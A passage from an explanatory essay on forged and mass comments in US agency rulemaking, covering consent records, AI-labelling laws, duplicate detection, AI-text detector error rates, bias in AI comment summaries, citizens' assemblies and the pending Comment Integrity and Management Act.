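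A federal law against false statements to the government reaches further, since it covers any false statement that is deliberate and material, meaning it could influence a decision. A comment from an invented physician who reports first-hand experience fits that description. It is less clear whether a fake name on a form letter does. If an agency insists it never counts comments, a defendant can argue that a thousand extra names could not have influenced its decision.

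Lawmakers could avoid the problem of proving knowledge by requiring campaigns to keep evidence of each person's consent and produce it on request. An agency would ask for the records of, say, 200 randomly chosen senders and phone some of them. This would have exposed most of the 2017 firms quickly, because they had no genuine records to produce. A commercial vendor can store the records automatically, but a tenants' association that collects signatures on a clipboard would struggle to keep them, so the duty should probably apply only to campaigns that send more than a certain number of messages.

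Neither penalties nor records can show what the sender believes. A site could require people to open the letter and tick a box saying they agree with it. That would prevent some careless submissions, but people who want the gift card would tick the box too.

### Why labelling AI text does not address consent

Disclosure laws require less than identity checks do. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot complies. As passed, the law covers only websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. It doesn't mention regulations, so it doesn't cover a bot that floods a docket on water heaters with comments.

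The EU's AI Act is broader. Its transparency duties, in Article 50, took effect on August 2, 2026, although companies whose text and image generators were already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to the output. The article also requires:

- AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious
- organisations to disclose deepfakes
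- organisations to disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility

The exception for reviewed text is sensible for a newspaper, but it shows that labeling text has little to do with counting people. A consultant could review 10,000 letters, take responsibility for the wording and send them under stolen names. The letters might also be exempt from the labeling duty because the consultant sent them privately to officials instead of publishing them.

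A law could require a label on every comment that AI helped to write. If officials then gave labelled comments less weight, they would discount a comment that a farmer drafted with a language model but fully count 1,000 copies of a human-written template sent under stolen names. A firm willing to forge names would also be willing to leave the label off comments it wrote with AI.

Labels on comments written with automated tools help officials judge how much effort went into them, since a labelled comment may have taken only five minutes. They also help social media readers who want to know whether there is a person to argue with.

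### Grouping similar comments

Detection requires nothing from commenters in advance, so it appeals to agencies with open dockets. Older detection methods look for similar wording. Checking every pair of comments in a docket of 100,000 would take almost 5 billion comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids most of them by splitting each comment into short, overlapping runs of words and converting these into a compact fingerprint. Comments that share most of their wording tend to have similar fingerprints, so the software compares only likely matches.

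Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, used MinHash to group similar comments in a collection of 42.3 million sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. They linked only about 18 percent of the comments to an agency's response, but that figure largely describes one agency, because more than 30 million of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission. When they counted each group once, the share with a response was between 27 and 87 percent, depending on the agency.

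Grouping similar letters saves reading time and shows officials how much of a total comes from campaigns. It can't show whether the people in a group agreed to anything. Staff who read one example from each group may also miss a paragraph that a supporter added to a form letter. The method fails on reworded letters unless the software compares arguments instead of words.

Another approach, proposed by Schroeder and colleagues, is for social media platforms to continuously monitor behaviour for patterns of coordination that are statistically unlikely among independent people. One advantage is that nobody has to rule on whether a post is true. The researchers expect attackers to train their agents to imitate real movements, so they aim to make fakery more expensive and more likely to be detected, rather than to prevent it.

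Tools that detect coordination can also flag real movements, because those coordinate too. Almost any such tool would flag the advocacy group's form letters that reached the net neutrality docket in a single second. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that governments could use detection rules selectively against platforms. Platforms, for their part, have a reason to ignore fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures they sell to advertisers.

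The displayed totals also became harder to inflate once regulations.gov dropped its field for the number of people a comment represents. Marcum and Haddad noticed the change on a Census Bureau proposal about who counts as a resident in 2030. Campaigns were sending comments very quickly, and Marcum and Haddad expected someone to inflate the total, but the gap between the number of comments received and the number published stayed fairly steady.

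### What a 1 percent error rate does

Agencies that want to screen out AI-written comments can't rely on untrained readers. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which readers were right 50 to 55 percent of the time, little better than chance.

Software can do much better, but accuracy varies widely between tools. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays that Chinese students had written without AI, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent on average. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in 2025 that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on their samples, even on short passages, while an older free one wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. Suvanto and colleagues warn that detectors generally do worse on short texts, which would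 include the typical campaign comment, and that people can alter AI text to evade them.

Suppose a detector recognises 95 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of text written without AI. If people wrote all 100,000 comments in a docket without AI, it would flag 1,000 of them. A more realistic docket might contain 80,000 comments written without AI, 15,000 from real people who used AI and approved the result, and 5,000 from invented people.

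| Who sent the comments | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people who wrote unaided | 80,000 | 1% | 800 |
| Real people who used AI | 15,000 | 95% | 14,250 |
| Invented people | 5,000 | 95% | 4,750 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 19,800 |

An agency that discarded the flagged comments would remove 4,750 fakes and 15,050 comments from real people. Only 800 of those 15,050 would have been flagged by mistake. A perfect detector would do almost as much harm, because it would correctly flag the comments of all 15,000 real people who had used AI.

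The 800 mistakes may also be spread unevenly. Suppose 5,000 of the unaided writers are using their second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of them, or 500 people. If it wrongly flags only 0.4 percent of the other 75,000, or 300 people, the overall error rate is still 1 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that rate even though second-language writers were 25 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

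Before using a detector on anyone, agencies could measure how often it wrongly flags ordinary commenters by running it on the millions of comments they have from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Suvanto and colleagues tested their detector this way on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from the same period, when almost any flag had to be a mistake.

Even a correct finding that AI wrote a comment should only prompt a closer look. If 3,000 AI-written comments arrive from one network and none of the senders answers an email, the agency has grounds for suspicion from those two facts, and the writing style adds little.

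### Weighing arguments instead of totals

Most of these checks would be unnecessary if nobody relied on the count. Marcum and Paine, who used to read public comments as federal officials, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. An agency can list the distinct arguments and answer each one.

Spangher and colleagues offer some evidence that agencies respond to commenters' arguments. They used language models to match points in comments with changes in final rules. The new text directly adopted the wording of about 11 percent of the matched comments where an agency had modified a provision, and 26 percent where it had added one. These figures can't prove influence, since an agency and a commenter may both have borrowed a phrase from the same statute, but they fit the view that specific suggestions influence rules more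 than the number of comments does.

An agency that weighs arguments and ignores numbers favours companies with good lawyers. It also discards information that officials sometimes need and expert arguments can't provide, such as how many residents would mind a park closing at dusk. And it has to check claims of personal experience more carefully.

### When AI reads the comments

Weighing every argument takes time, so agencies are turning to AI. According to Spangher and colleagues, at least seven federal agencies report using it to help analyse comments. *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran, 2023) describes such software as a powerful answer to mass comments that brings its own risks. For example, it may treat some writers better than others.

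Comments can be lost before a model reads them. Only about 71 percent of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected were usable after processing, partly because the software could not read some PDFs. The share was as low as 43 percent at one agency. If an agency's own system has similar problems, it may lose a person's handwritten letter but keep a law firm's neatly formatted file.

Spangher and colleagues also prompted language models to suggest changes to proposed rules and compared their feedback with human comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of it matched. Most models' feedback agreed with up to 68 percent of the claims made by government bodies. It agreed least with labour unions' claims, in one case with only 26 percent. Prompting a model to answer as a particular kind of person did not remove the imbalance.

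This test measured what models suggest, so a model could do badly on it and still summarise a union's letter accurately. But a summary has to leave things out, and a model may drop points that rarely appear in its own answers. Writing style could matter too. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models assigned less prestigious jobs to people whose sentences were in African American English, even though nothing else indicated their race.

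An agency could test whether its summary software favors polished writing by writing 200 arguments twice, once in polished English and once in rough English, and checking whether both versions appear in the summary equally often. Staff could also read a few hundred randomly chosen comments and look for points the software missed.

Missed points can also cause legal trouble. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI.

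### Asking a random sample

Officials who want to know what the public thinks can survey people chosen at random, which keeps out nearly all invented supporters and counts each person once. A truly random sample of 1,000 respondents has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether the population is one million or 300 million.

A citizens' assembly adds time to learn. Climate Assembly UK, which six committees of the House of Commons commissioned, worked like this:

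1. The organisers posted invitations to 30,000 households in late 2019.
2. Fewer than 2,000 people offered to take part.
3. A computer selected 110 of them to match the population on age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and concern about climate change.
4. Over several weekends in 2020, the members heard from experts and campaigners, questioned them and discussed the options in small groups.
5. They voted by secret ballot on recommendations to Parliament.

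The assembly cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,700 per member. That is affordable for a national climate policy but far too expensive for a maintenance order on one model of Airbus. More than nine in ten households contacted did not respond. Matching the members on their level of concern corrected for one likely bias, but people who give up several weekends to discuss policy may be unusual in other ways.

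Random samples tend to miss small groups, even when those groups have the most at stake. If a bypass will run past ten houses in a city of a million people, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include nobody who lives in them. A poll can show what residents think of the road, but officials still need an open comment period to learn that it will flood someone's cellar.

### The Administrative Conference and the House bill

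The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted its recommendation on mass and false comments on June 17, 2021, according to the Free State Foundation (2021). The recommendation, which agencies don't have to follow, asked the General Services Administration to provide a common tool for finding duplicates and advised agencies to explain publicly how they handle comments.

Randolph May, the foundation's president, generally supported the recommendation but added a separate statement. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* describes the recommendation as advice on avoiding another comment war like the one over net neutrality. An essay listed in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Conference of the United States* proposed that agencies consult people in other ways to reduce the demand for mass comments.

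ACUS is now returning to the subject. On October 26, 2026, it asked the public how agencies should process comments, with replies due December 28, according to PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). The project covers how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) puts the full membership's meeting in December 2027 or June 2028, so new advice is at least a year away.

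Congress may act first. H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), revives a bill that passed the House in 2024. As Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced it in July, it would require agencies to:

- verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment
- identify mass comments where practicable and label the public copies
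- adopt a policy within a year on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments

The bill would let agencies post one example of a mass comment with the number of copies they received. The White House budget office would issue guidance within 240 days, and the Government Accountability Office would report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are. The bill includes a statement that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments.

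On July 22 the House Oversight Committee voted 24–19 to send an amended version of the bill to the full House, the latest step listed in LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). Republicans cast all the votes in favour and Democrats all the votes against, according to Legis1. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

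The human check offers less protection than it appears to. Regulations.gov already has a CAPTCHA, and a person paid to paste in 1,000 forged letters would pass the check. A strict check could also block a comment that passes all four tests if an AI agent files it, even when the agent's owner has read and approved it. The text as introduced does not require confirmation of the sender's name or consent.

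Posting a single example could make forgery harder to discover. Sarah Reeves learned of a comment filed in her dead mother's name because the FCC had published it. If an agency posts one letter marked "40,000 copies" and withholds the names, relatives, journalists and the people named have nothing to search. The agency could keep the docket short and still protect the people named by adding a page where people can check whether their own name is among the 40,000.
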